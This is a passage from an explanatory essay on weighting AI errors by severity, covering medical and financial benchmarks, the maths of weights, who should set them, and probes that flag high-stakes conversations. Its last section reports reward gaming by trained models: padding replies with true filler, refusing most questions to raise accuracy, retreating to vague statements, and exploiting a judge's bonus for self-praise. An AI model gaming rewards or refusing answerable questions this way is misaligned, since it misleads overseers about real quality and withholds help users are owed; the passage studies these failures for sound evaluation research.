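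Physicians also leave out steps they should include. Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians six cases each, some with access to GPT-5.4 and some without. Those with access wrote better plans, but they frequently omitted appropriate steps that the model had suggested. If they had added all of the model's recommendations to their own, their plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or the model's.

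The obvious remedy is to penalise omissions as well as errors, as NOHARM does. But this requires knowing what a complete answer would contain. NOHARM needed about 42 possible actions and 127 expert ratings for each consultation, which would be very expensive for the tens of thousands of questions in a typical training run. A false claim is easier to penalise because a judge can check it without knowing what else the reply should have included.

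### Letting good points offset a dangerous one

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the marking criteria. Each criterion describes something a reply should or should not do and is worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply might earn points for asking how old a child is and lose them for recommending an unsafe dose. A model grades the reply against these criteria, and the score is the total divided by the most points a reply could earn.

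The physicians' points reflect the stakes more directly than a general scale could, because they apply to one person's situation. Since some points are positive, omissions also lower the score. But points earned for good content can outweigh the penalty for a dangerous error. Suppose a question about a child's fever has 40 points available. A thorough reply earns 36 and loses 8 for a wrong dose, leaving 28 points, or 70 percent. A shorter reply with no errors earns 26, or 65 percent, so it scores lower than the reply with the wrong dose.

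Two benchmarks from 2026 limit this kind of compensation by capping the score of any output that contains a serious error. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests software that converts pages of documents into text and tables. A wrong digit on a long page barely changes ordinary similarity scores, even if it changes the amount on an invoice. The team sorted 240 types of error into critical, major and minor, and identified 90 harmless variations, such as writing 1,250 as 1250. They set how far each type of error should lower the score, then had coding agents revise the scoring program until the agents could find no further improvement. The finished program meets most but not all of these targets. On formatting, for example, it penalises 96 percent of critical errors heavily enough, compared with 5 percent for the formatting score in the previous version of the benchmark.

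The final score is the lower of two numbers. One measures how much of the page the software recovered, and the other starts at 100 and falls with each error according to its severity. On tables, the first number alone rated only 50 out of 100 for compliance with the team's rules. Taking the lower of the two raised the rating to 88. However, the rules require a deduction of at least 10 points for a critical error and allow anything from 1 to 25 for a minor one, so a scoring program could deduct more for a typo than for a wrong amount and still comply.

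*AgenticFinBench* (2026) uses penalties and caps together. It gives AI agents 230 financial tasks, such as researching a company, and marks each answer out of 100.

| Severity of the error | Points lost | Highest score still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: does not weaken the answer | 3 | 100 |
| Major: weakens an important fact or comparison | 12 | 100 |
| Critical: reverses the conclusion or breaks a key calculation | 25 | 60 |
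| Fundamental: gets the core idea of the question backwards | 80 | 20 |

An answer that would otherwise earn 95 points falls to 70 for a critical error, and the cap then lowers it to 60, however good the rest of the analysis is. A drawback of the cap is that an additional 3-point error in the same answer would not lower the score. If one mistake leads to several false claims, the benchmark deducts for it only once.

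The benchmark also shows that severity weights can penalise only the errors an evaluator finds. Its researchers first scored 18 agents on written criteria alone, then checked the claims in each answer against the agent's records and outside sources. The check lowered the leading agent's average by 7.58 points and moved it to fourth place. The criteria already included penalties for serious mistakes, so the drop came mainly from false claims that the researchers hadn't looked for in the first round.

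### ERRORQUAKE: equal error rates, unequal errors

Even an accurate count of errors can hide differences in how bad they are. Wang tested this by giving 21 open models ERRORQUAKE's 10,000 questions, which cover eight fields, including biology, law and finance. Judge models scored each reply from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a major fabrication.

Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger one from Meta, each got about 5,300 questions wrong, or a little over 55 percent of those scored. Gemma made 371 errors at level 3 or above. Llama made only 107 at level 2.5 or above, so it made fewer than a third as many as Gemma at level 3 or above. A benchmark that only counted errors would give the two models about the same score.

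Wang summarises the severity of each model's errors with a slope, *b*, which seismologists use to describe the steady factor by which earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. Errors become ten times rarer with each additional point of severity if *b* is 1, but only about three times rarer if *b* is 0.5, so a lower *b* means a larger share of errors are severe. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes by human ratings, compared with only 31 by the model judges' scores.

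The smaller count is easier to trust because Wang describes a human study of 519 replies from 15 of the models, and 15 models can form only 105 pairs. The paper doesn't make clear how human ratings came to cover all 21 models.

A different slope also doesn't always mean more severe errors. In Wang's main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral 14B have the same error rate but slopes of 0.66 and 1.12. The lower slope suggests that DeepSeek makes more severe errors, yet the paper projects almost the same number of errors at level 3 or above for both models, about 4,260 per million questions. One likely reason is that the method chooses a different starting level for each model. In the full data, it fitted DeepSeek's slope to all its errors but Ministral's only to those at level 2.5 or above. The paper also directly compared how often models with similar error rates reached level 3, and the difference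 was significant in 58 pairs. This supports the general conclusion without relying on the slope.

The ratings are a weak point. The averaged scores of three human experts had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 means perfect agreement, while those of two model judges had a reliability of 0.545. Averaging over more raters explains part of the difference, but a single expert (0.66) was also more reliable than a single judge (0.37). The judges also tended to be too harsh. Wang checked 340 replies that the judges had scored 2 and found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In many of these cases, the judge had mistaken a careful qualification for an error. If a developer used such scores as severity weights in training, the model would lose points for qualifying its claims carefully.

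Wang set several tests in advance and reports the ones that failed.

| Test | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors on easy questions predict which models make the most major errors on hard ones | Correlation of at least 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Small errors also predict how many major errors each model makes | Within a factor of 1.5 for 65 percent of models | 19 percent of models |
| The ranking by slope survives a coarser scale | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.43 with seven levels, 0.16 with five |
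| The ranking survives a correction for harsh judges | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.847 |

Severe errors are rare, so measuring their rate directly takes many questions. Estimating it from common, minor errors gave too low a figure for most models and too high a figure for none. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model makes dangerous mistakes therefore has to ask it enough questions where such mistakes are possible.

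The result for coarser scales is harder to dismiss than the narrow miss on harsh judges. Most severity schemes have three or four levels. In a pilot study, a human rater could reliably tell apart only six of ERRORQUAKE's nine levels, so the ranking depends on distinctions that people struggle to make.

ERRORQUAKE's scale measures how false a statement is more than how much harm it could do, so an evaluator who wants to penalise harm would need to rate the same replies again on a different scale. Wang's conclusion that severe errors differ in kind from mild ones is also partly true by definition, because the scale reserves its top two levels for fabrication. Wang bases this conclusion on the finding that fabrications make up 39 percent of the errors between levels 2 and 4 and none of those at level 1 or below.

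### How much weights can change a score

A simple calculation shows how far severity weights can move a result. Suppose a test has *n* items, and item *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the model gets the item wrong and 0 if it does not. The weighted error rate is

Σ*w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ.

No weight is larger than the largest one, *w*max, so the top of the fraction is at most *w*max × Σ*e*ᵢ. The bottom is *n* times the average weight. Therefore

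weighted error rate ≤ (largest weight / average weight) × plain error rate.

A test of 100 items might have 20 at weight 3, 30 at weight 2 and 50 at weight 1. The weights add up to 60 + 60 + 50 = 170, so the average weight is 1.7. The weighted error rate can therefore be at most 3/1.7, or about 1.76, times the plain error rate, and at least 1/1.7, or about 0.59, times it. A model that gets 10 items wrong has a plain error rate of 10 percent. Its weighted rate is 17.6 percent if all 10 errors are on items with weight 3, and 5.9 percent if they are all on items with weight 1.

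Together, the two limits mean that weights can reverse the ranking of two models tested on the same items only if the model with more errors makes fewer than *w*max/*w*min times as many as the other, which here is three times. A model with 10 errors could therefore rank below one with 25, but not below one with 35.

Steeper weights can change a model's error rate more, especially when dangerous items are rare. If one item in 100 has a weight of 24 and the rest have a weight of 1, the average weight is 1.23, and the weighted error rate can be at most 19.5 times the plain rate. A model that fails only the dangerous item reaches this limit, with a plain error rate of 1 percent and a weighted rate of 19.5 percent. Such a test would be sensitive to dangerous errors, but one lucky or unlucky answer on that item would shift the weighted rate by 19.5 percentage points. A benchmark with steep weights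 therefore needs many dangerous items to be reliable.

These limits apply to scores that count errors, but not directly to scores with caps or to net scores, which also depend on how many questions a model answers correctly.

### Coverage can change when rankings do not

Weights usually change scores much less than the limit allows, because a model's errors are rarely all on the most dangerous items. But even a small change in the error rate can greatly affect how many answers a hospital could accept without review.

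Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, study five open models that answer questions about medical images. They assume that a hospital automatically accepts answers whose confidence score is above a threshold and sends the rest to a doctor. They ask how many answers the hospital could accept this way if no more than 20 percent of the accepted answers can be wrong. The main analysis counts all errors equally.

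An additional analysis sorted 41 types of question into low, moderate and high harm. Identifying the kind of scan, for example, is less consequential than finding an abnormality. The analysis weighted both the error rate and the coverage by harm, so a high-harm question counts as a larger part of the workload. The table gives the results for BICR, a confidence score that a small added program calculates from a model's internal activity.

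| Weights for low, moderate and high harm | Coverage on SLAKE (%) | Coverage on GMAI-MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 34.6 | 4.5 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 24.6 | 6.9 |
| 1, 3, 9 | 19.9 | 7.7 |

On SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, the steepest weights cut coverage by roughly half for all five confidence scores compared. Only two adjacent scores swapped places in the ranking. A hospital could therefore have ignored the weights when choosing a confidence score, but not when deciding how many doctors it would still need.

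On GMAI-MMBench, which covers many kinds of medical image, coverage rose slightly. The result differed from SLAKE's because the models found different kinds of question hard. On SLAKE, their accuracy was 79 percent on low-harm questions and 43 percent on high-harm ones. On GMAI-MMBench, it was 38 percent on low-harm questions and 50 percent on high-harm ones, because the models were better at diagnosing diseases than at judging image quality. Giving more weight to harm makes a system look worse only if it is less accurate on high-harm questions.

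The effect on the overall error rate is small. The steepest weights raise the error rate over all SLAKE answers from 39 to about 46 percent, calculated from the accuracies and question mix that Khanmohammadi and colleagues report. This increase, a factor of 1.17, is far below the limit of 2.57 for these weights. On GMAI-MMBench, the error rate falls from 53 to about 51 percent.

Coverage fell much more on SLAKE for two reasons. First, the answers that BICR accepted under equal weights were mostly easy ones, and only 5 percent of them were on high-harm questions, compared with 15 percent of the whole dataset. With the steepest weights, the share of the workload made up by those same answers would fall from 35 percent to about 28 percent. Second, errors on the more harmful questions counted for more, so the hospital would have to set a stricter threshold and accept fewer answers to stay within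 the same 20 percent limit. This accounted for the rest of the fall in coverage, from 28 to 20 percent.

These figures are best-case because the researchers chose each threshold using the same answers they used to measure coverage. A language model drafted the harm tiers and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician did. A hospital that disagreed about which errors are dangerous could get a different figure from the same answers.

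## Who sets the weights, and how stakes are estimated from context

In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues objected that matching penalties to real harms is impractical. The objection is convincing for exact penalties but much less so for rough classes of severity, which usually work almost as well. Recognising which class a conversation belongs to is harder, because people often leave out the facts that would make an error dangerous.

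### Disagreement over hidden penalties

Kalai and colleagues also doubted that companies would agree on the right penalties if a benchmark did not state them. Students would likewise complain about an exam that deducted an unspecified amount for mistakes. The size of the penalty can determine which model ranks first, as it did with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Stating the penalty in the rubric avoids the dispute, even if the penalty is arbitrary or random, because one model may then be best at every threshold.

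In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a good score as approximating how useful a reply is in its context. They suggest checking whether a model recognises danger by itself with a test that hides the penalties. Such a test might include the same question about an elevator's capacity twice, once from a student revising for an exam, with a penalty of 1, and once from a technician about to load the elevator, with a penalty of 9. A model that is 70 percent sure of the figure should give it to the student and withhold it from the technician.

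Sometimes a marker can't judge an answer from the text alone. In the preprint's example, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. A marker who sees only the exchange can't tell that the answer is wrong. The exchange may also not show how much harm a false answer could do.

### What a wrong weight costs

Suppose the true penalty for stating a wrong load limit is 9, but an evaluator sets it at 1. The model's confidence threshold for answering falls from 90 to 50 percent, so it answers when it is 70 percent sure. Its expected score under the true penalty is 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2.0, compared with 0 for abstaining. If the evaluator instead sets a penalty of 9 for an acronym question whose true penalty is 1, the model abstains at 70 percent confidence and loses an expected 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. In this example, underestimating the stakes loses five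 times as many points as overestimating them.

A short calculation shows how accurate a weight needs to be. Answering has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which equals (1 + *L*)(*p* − *t*), where *t* is the correct threshold. If the evaluator uses the threshold *t*′ instead, the model makes the wrong choice only when its confidence lies between *t* and *t*′. If its confidence is accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss per question is

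(1 + *L*)(*t* − *t*′)²/2.

| Penalty used when the true one is 9 | Threshold | Average points lost per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Using a weight of 5 or 19 instead of 9 makes almost no difference, so three or four severity classes would give most of the benefit of exact weights. An evaluator who can't decide between two classes should usually choose the higher one.

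That advice assumes silence does no harm. If a person with chest pain would lose 5 points by getting no answer, the confidence threshold for answering, at a penalty of 9, is only 40 percent. A model that ignored the harm from silence would withhold an answer it was 70 percent sure of, and the person would lose 5 points instead of an expected 2. Evaluators therefore need a rough estimate of the harm from silence as well as from error.

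### Developers

Developers already rank errors. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). Kalai and colleagues shorten this to right answer, no answer, wrong answer, and call the ranking vague.

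The ranking orders the outcomes but does not specify how much better one is than another, so it is compatible with almost any level of caution. In the table below, a confident right answer earns 1 point and silence earns 0. Both rows follow OpenAI's ranking.

| Question | Hedged right | Hedged wrong | Confident wrong | Stay silent below | Drop the hedge above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1 | 20% | 80% |
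| Elevator limit | 0.8 | −3 | −9 | 79% | 97% |

At 70 percent confidence, the model should offer a hedged guess at the acronym and no figure for the elevator.

OpenAI leaves the model to judge how high the stakes are. Its 2025 Model Spec tells the model to consider what could happen if someone relied on a wrong answer, from embarrassment to serious physical harm, and to express uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high. In one example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. Guessing that it is ibuprofen breaks the guidance, and so does replying only "I can't answer that". The model should ask for the name of the medication.

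In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including minimising harm and being honest (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

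In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and found them similar in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness in guidance on stakes, because a model that isn't given numbers has to learn the boundaries between classes of severity from examples.

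Letting developers set the weights is practical because they run the training, can see many of the failures and can correct a bad weight quickly. But they don't suffer most of the harm, and they have interests of their own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists keeping the company's licence to operate as a goal. A company with that goal might penalise errors that could lead to lawsuits more heavily than failures to answer, which rarely do. If customers preferred models that always answer, it might also hesitate to raise its thresholds for answering unless competitors did the same.

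### Expert panels

Experts can judge harms that a developer might miss, as physicians did when they rated possible actions for NOHARM and wrote marking criteria for HealthBench. Some expert judgments are already available. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, publishes lists of high-alert medications, such as insulin and blood thinners. It lists drugs because mistakes with them do more damage, whether or not mistakes are more common. This is almost exactly the information needed to set a severity weight, and a developer could use it to raise the penalty for false statements on every dosage question about a listed drug without convening a panel.

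Panels are expensive, however, and each knows only its own field. Doctors can rank dosage errors but have no special knowledge of elevators, so someone still has to put dosage errors and elevator errors on a common scale. Expertise also can't settle how many needless hospital trips are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency, which is the kind of value judgement Rudner thought scientists had to make.

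### Users

The user often knows best what she will do with the answer. But users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, and few would know whether to ask for 80 or 95 percent. Many models would not follow the number closely even if users gave one.

People can describe their situation more easily than they can choose a threshold. A statement such as "I'm about to load the elevator" gives a model most of the information required to estimate the stakes.

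User control is also less appropriate when other people bear the risk. A building manager may accept a 60 percent chance that an elevator's load limit is right, but her passengers have not agreed to it. A sensible rule would let users demand more caution on any subject, but less caution only when they alone would be harmed. OpenAI already divides authority in a similar way. Newsroom America reports that the company sets the boundaries, businesses direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

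### Regulators

Regulators can protect people who never see the conversation and hold competing companies to the same rules. They also have experience grading harm by its setting. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published a scheme that sorts medical software by the patient's condition and by how much a decision depends on the software. Category IV is for software with the greatest potential effect on patients.

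| Patient's condition | Software informs care | Software drives care | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

The same wrong output can therefore fall into any of four categories. A developer could use the table to assign each category a penalty, such as 1, 3, 9 and 99, although the regulators did not intend the categories as numbers.

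The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter obligations for high-risk systems. These include systems that triage emergency patients and, if EU product rules require an independent assessment, AI that serves as a safety component of an elevator. A general chatbot that misstates an elevator's capacity would normally fall outside this class, because the classification depends on what the provider intended the system to do. Risk classes suit products with one purpose, but the stakes of a chatbot's answers can change from one question to the next, as when a user asks about an acronym and then about insulin.

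The Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A severity weight should include only how severe the harm would be, because the expected score already multiplies the penalty by the chance of error, 1 − *p*. Including likelihood in the weight would count it twice, and a rare but deadly error could end up with the same weight as a common nuisance.

### A standard for negligent falsehoods

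*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. The standard does not require proof that a system meant to deceive. Institutions would evaluate systems against it before and after release.

The standard could account for stakes through the word "unacceptably". The acceptable chance of error would be 50 percent for an acronym with a penalty of 1, and 10 percent for a load limit with a penalty of 9. This standard would cover a chatbot's remark about an elevator, which a product category would not.

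Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture the institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. Severity weights would make this easier. Officials who couldn't declare reports of police violence false could instead declare errors on the subject exceptionally harmful. At a penalty of 999, a model would need 99.9 percent confidence to make a claim about it, and would withhold many true statements along with the false ones. Publishing the weights would at least let outsiders see which subjects had high ones.

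### Asking people to choose between errors

Few people can say how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless trip to hospital, but they may be able to choose between two outcomes. In 2019 Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues developed a method based on such choices, called metric elicitation. A person compares pairs of classifiers that make different mixes of errors and picks the better one in each pair. These choices show how heavily that person weighs each kind of error.

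Suppose a doctor considers a missed emergency 20 times as bad as a needless trip but has never put a number on it. An interviewer assumes only that the ratio is between 1 and 100, and chooses each question to halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale.

| Needless trips offered in place of one missed emergency | Doctor prefers | Possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The needless trips | 10 to 100 |
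| 32 | The missed emergency | 10 to 32 |
| 18 | The needless trips | 18 to 32 |
| 24 | The missed emergency | 18 to 24 |

Four answers are enough for a usable weight, since small mistakes in the ratio matter little. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the number of questions grows slowly as the required precision increases, and that their method tolerates some noise in the answers. Comparing ten kinds of error would take nine ratios, or about 36 questions at four per ratio.

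The method recovers the preferences of the people who answer, and they may know little about the harms involved. Someone who has never heard of diabetic ketoacidosis can't sensibly compare missing it with a needless trip. Doctors, patients and hospital managers may also give very different ratios, and someone would have to decide how to combine them.

### Inferring weights from the direction of errors

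Past behaviour can also reveal a forecaster's weights. In 2005 the economists Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann showed how to estimate these weights from the direction of forecast errors, without knowing how the forecaster made the forecasts. A forecaster who considers overstatement much worse than understatement will aim low, so her forecasts will be too low more often than too high.

In the simplest case, the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the error. If a share *s* of the forecasts turn out too high, the forecaster behaves as if overstating were (1 − *s*)/*s* times as bad as understating. An engineer whose estimates of load limits are too high 10 percent of the time behaves as if overstating were 9 times as bad. If they are too high half the time, the engineer behaves as if both errors were equally bad. This is the earlier rule for choosing a cautious load limit, applied in reverse.

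Elliott and colleagues applied the method to IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. Treating errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other could change the verdict on whether the forecasts were rational. A forecast that looks biased when both are treated as equally bad may be a sensible attempt to avoid the worse error.

The forecaster may also simply be biased. An engineer who misreads a table and always gets low figures will appear to fear overstatement. Elliott and colleagues' test can catch some of these cases by checking whether information available at the time could have predicted the errors. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few forecasts. If 4 of 40 are too high, the ratio is 9, but the data are consistent with anything from about 3 to 35.

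This method needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the stated probabilities that the triage analysis of ChatGPT Health's competitors needed from each model. A developer could use it to learn weights from experienced engineers' forecasts. Estimating the weights from a chatbot's own errors and then using them to train that chatbot would only reinforce its existing caution or carelessness.

### Phrase lists

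A program has to assign each conversation to one of the classes, and the simplest way is to look for particular words. The Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score, the measure of risky medical wording from *Beyond Accuracy*, adds up the weights of the phrases in a reply and divides the total by 1 + log(1 + *n*), where *n* is the reply's length in tokens (words or word fragments). Phrases that discourage someone from seeking care have a higher weight than phrases that urge them to seek it. The weights rank phrases by severity but do not measure harm.

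The test used 200 invented patient questions and three small models from the same family. The largest model gave treatment directions in 31 percent of its replies and cues of urgency in 34 percent, while the middle-sized model gave each in less than 3 percent. None of the three stated a dose. Because the score doesn't measure whether replies are correct, these figures can't show which model was safer.

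A phrase list would work better on the user's question than on the model's reply. If the word "insulin" in a patient's message raised the penalty for a wrong answer, the model could not lower the penalty by choosing milder words. The method would need little compute and be easy to inspect, but it would give a pharmacology student the same penalty as a patient about to inject a dose. It would also miss someone who wrote "my sugar shot".

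### Judges who know the user's circumstances

A model judge can consider a user's whole situation if the evaluator describes it. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much such a description changes the judge's ratings. Health and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary people with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as illness, debt and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered general questions about health and money. Another OpenAI model, o3, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

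When the judge did not see the user's profile, the replies averaged about 5, or "safe". When it did, the average fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people. For people of medium vulnerability, it fell to about 4 on health and hardly changed on finance. Replies to the least vulnerable people scored 5 to 6.

The team then tested whether users could close the gap by describing themselves. Adding up to five facts to the question raised the score for highly vulnerable people from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. The gap remained even though the five facts users said they would be most likely to mention largely matched the five that professionals considered most relevant, with an average overlap of 4.5 on health questions and 3.75 on finance questions. Users may also share fewer facts in practice than they said they would.

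Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts. The judge might lower its rating when a profile lists many debts and illnesses, even if these have no bearing on the advice. Adding irrelevant hardships to some profiles would test for this. The direction of the result is still believable, since advice to put savings into a long-term investment is riskier for someone who may need the money next month.

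The ratings cannot serve directly as severity weights because they combine the likelihood of harm, its severity and the safeguards in the reply. To get a weight, an evaluator could show the judge only the profile and the question, and ask how badly acting on a wrong answer could hurt this person.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Running a large judge on every conversation takes a lot of compute. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tested a method that needs less in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The team trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise those that could lead to significant harm, then tested the probes on more realistic conversations.

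The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the same task, and needed about a millionth of the computation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using a probe as a first filter and sending the conversations it flags to a monitor that needs more computation.

That arrangement would suit severity weights. A probe could separate most acronym questions from most dosage questions, and a judge could then assign each flagged question to a class. The probe's threshold should be low, because a needless flag only adds a check, and missing a dangerous question leaves it with a penalty of 1, the worst mistake in the table of wrong weights.

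A probe can use only the information that reaches the model. If the user hasn't mentioned the elevator, or that she is pregnant, the model's internal activity can at most reflect a guess. The probe also learns what counts as high stakes from its training examples, so it will miss what the people who wrote and labelled them overlooked.

### When the setting remains unclear

A model that doesn't know the stakes can use the average penalty. Suppose 90 percent of the people who ask about a load limit are students, for whom a false answer has a penalty of 1, and 10 percent are technicians, for whom it has a penalty of 9. The average penalty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, which gives a threshold of 64 percent. A model that is 70 percent sure should answer, because its expected score is positive (0.7 − 1.8 × 0.3 = 0.16).

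If the model asked what the figure was for, it could answer the students, for 0.4 points each, and decline to give technicians a figure, for 0 points. The average score would rise to 0.36, so the question is worth asking if it inconveniences the user by less than 0.2 points. OpenAI's 2025 Spec similarly tells the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. With an acronym, the penalty is about 1 whoever is asking, so the model should answer without asking.

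## Audits of rewards and scores: how graded penalties are gamed

A model games a score when it raises the score without making its answers more reliable or useful. Most evidence of this comes from rewards that treat all errors equally, but models have also gamed weighted rewards. Severity weights can make the problem worse, because hiding or avoiding one heavily weighted error may raise the score as much as making several correct claims.

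### Five training methods, rerun

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran five methods for training models to be more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They first ran each method in its original setting, and none fully reproduced its published results. They then applied all five to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on biographies, fact-seeking instructions and two sets of short questions.

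No method made the model substantially more factual. Only two gains were significant. FactGRPO improved slightly on biographies, and FAITH's gain came from answering in a word or two. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, FAITH lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points and FactGRPO by about 18.

FactGRPO uses VeriScore, a program that splits a reply into claims and checks each one against web search results. If a reply makes *T* claims and the search results support *S* of them, the main part of the reward is *S*/(1 + *T*). A reply with 5 supported claims out of 10 gets 0.45, and one with 20 out of 40 gets 0.49, so longer replies get slightly more for the same precision. The reward also gives credit for true claims unrelated to the question, which Amatya and colleagues call filler.

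They grouped FactGRPO's biographies by the number of filler claims in each, without inserting any filler themselves, and found that the average reward rose with that number. For example, when asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The reply scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance, but relevance could add at most 0.1 to the reward.

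Filler raises the reward, but the study does not show that training made the model write more of it. About 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers. The rerun used only about a tenth of the original training steps, and longer training might have had a larger effect.

Amatya and colleagues also scored each method's replies with the other methods' rewards. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's replies higher than FLAME's own. The KnowRL and FAITH rewards both scored FLAME's replies higher than the untrained model's, although FLAME's replies scored no higher on any of the benchmarks. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's own replies highest, but only because all the others failed its format check. The researchers conclude that the rewards give more credit for length, format or brevity than for factuality.

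FAITH is the clearest case of very short answers, though its reward was probably not the main cause. Its biographies averaged 274 words before training and 3 words after, but they had already shrunk to 3 words during an earlier stage that used short example answers. The reward does let a fragment pass, because it accepts an answer that matches only part of the reference answer.

### How padding hides a dangerous falsehood

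Suppose a parent asks about a child's medicine, and the reply makes five important claims. Four are true, but the dose is dangerously wrong. Each claim has a weight of 9. *MAD-Fact* (2025) proposes a score that weights true and false claims alike by their importance:

weighted precision = weight of true claims / weight of all claims.

The reply scores 36/45, or 80 percent. An evaluator who instead weighted only the errors and counted each true claim as 1 would give it 4/13, or 31 percent. The model could then add ten true but trivial claims, such as that the medicine comes in a bottle, each with a weight of 1.

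| What the weights apply to | Before padding | After ten trivial claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain precision) | 4/5 = 80% | 14/15 = 93% |
| All claims | 36/45 = 80% | 46/55 = 84% |
| Errors only | 4/13 = 31% | 14/23 = 61% |

Weighting all claims makes padding much less effective, but it doesn't lower the original score, because the true claims are weighted as heavily as the false one. Weighting only errors makes the wrong dose count much more, but padding then nearly doubles the score. Adding 32 trivial claims would bring the score back to 80 percent. If trivial claims had zero weight, the score would stay at 31 percent however many the model added.

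Length hides errors in practice too. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracked precision from the first claim of a reply to the last. Replies with false key information had low precision at first, but their precision rose as the replies got longer.

*Core* (2024) tries to prevent padding by counting only claims that are informative and not repeated. Its researchers suspected that a model could get high precision by stating obvious facts or repeating whatever it was surest of. Amatya and colleagues found a case in which VeriScore counted the claim that a woman was a community leader twice, although the two versions differed only in a grammatical slip.

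A statement can be important for safety without being informative. Most people already know not to exceed the dose on the package, but leaving out that warning could do harm. A score for medical advice should therefore give credit for including it.

### Abstaining, vagueness and omission

A model can raise its score by refusing to answer. In the rerun of KnowRL's published model on 500 SimpleQA questions, refusals rose from 10 to 93 percent of the questions, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy still rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent because that figure leaves out refusals.

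No experiment has shown a model learning to refuse only high-stakes questions because their penalties are higher. It is reasonable to expect this, since high flat penalties have already made models stop answering altogether. A developer who looked only at the overall refusal rate could miss the problem, because that rate would hardly change if high-stakes questions were rare.

Retreating to vague wording has been easier to observe. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward. The model made fewer false claims, but it also learned to give irrelevant facts and broad, trivially true statements. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares the quality of replies, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 percent.

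That experiment used no severity weights. As the dose example showed, a weight that depends on the model's own statement would strengthen the incentive to be vague, but nobody seems to have tested this in training. One remedy is to give more credit for specific answers. *InFact* (2025) ranks acceptable answers from general to specific in its test, so an exact date could earn more credit than the right decade.

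Models trained with severity-weighted penalties have also replaced false statements with omissions, as in the ClaimDiff-RL experiment on image descriptions. This may be the hardest form of gaming to notice, because a fact-checker sees only fewer errors.

### Persuading the judge

Models can learn to influence a judge with features unrelated to quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a reward to study this. An ordinary judge scored each reply, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the reply contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise.

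Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On health conversations, training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

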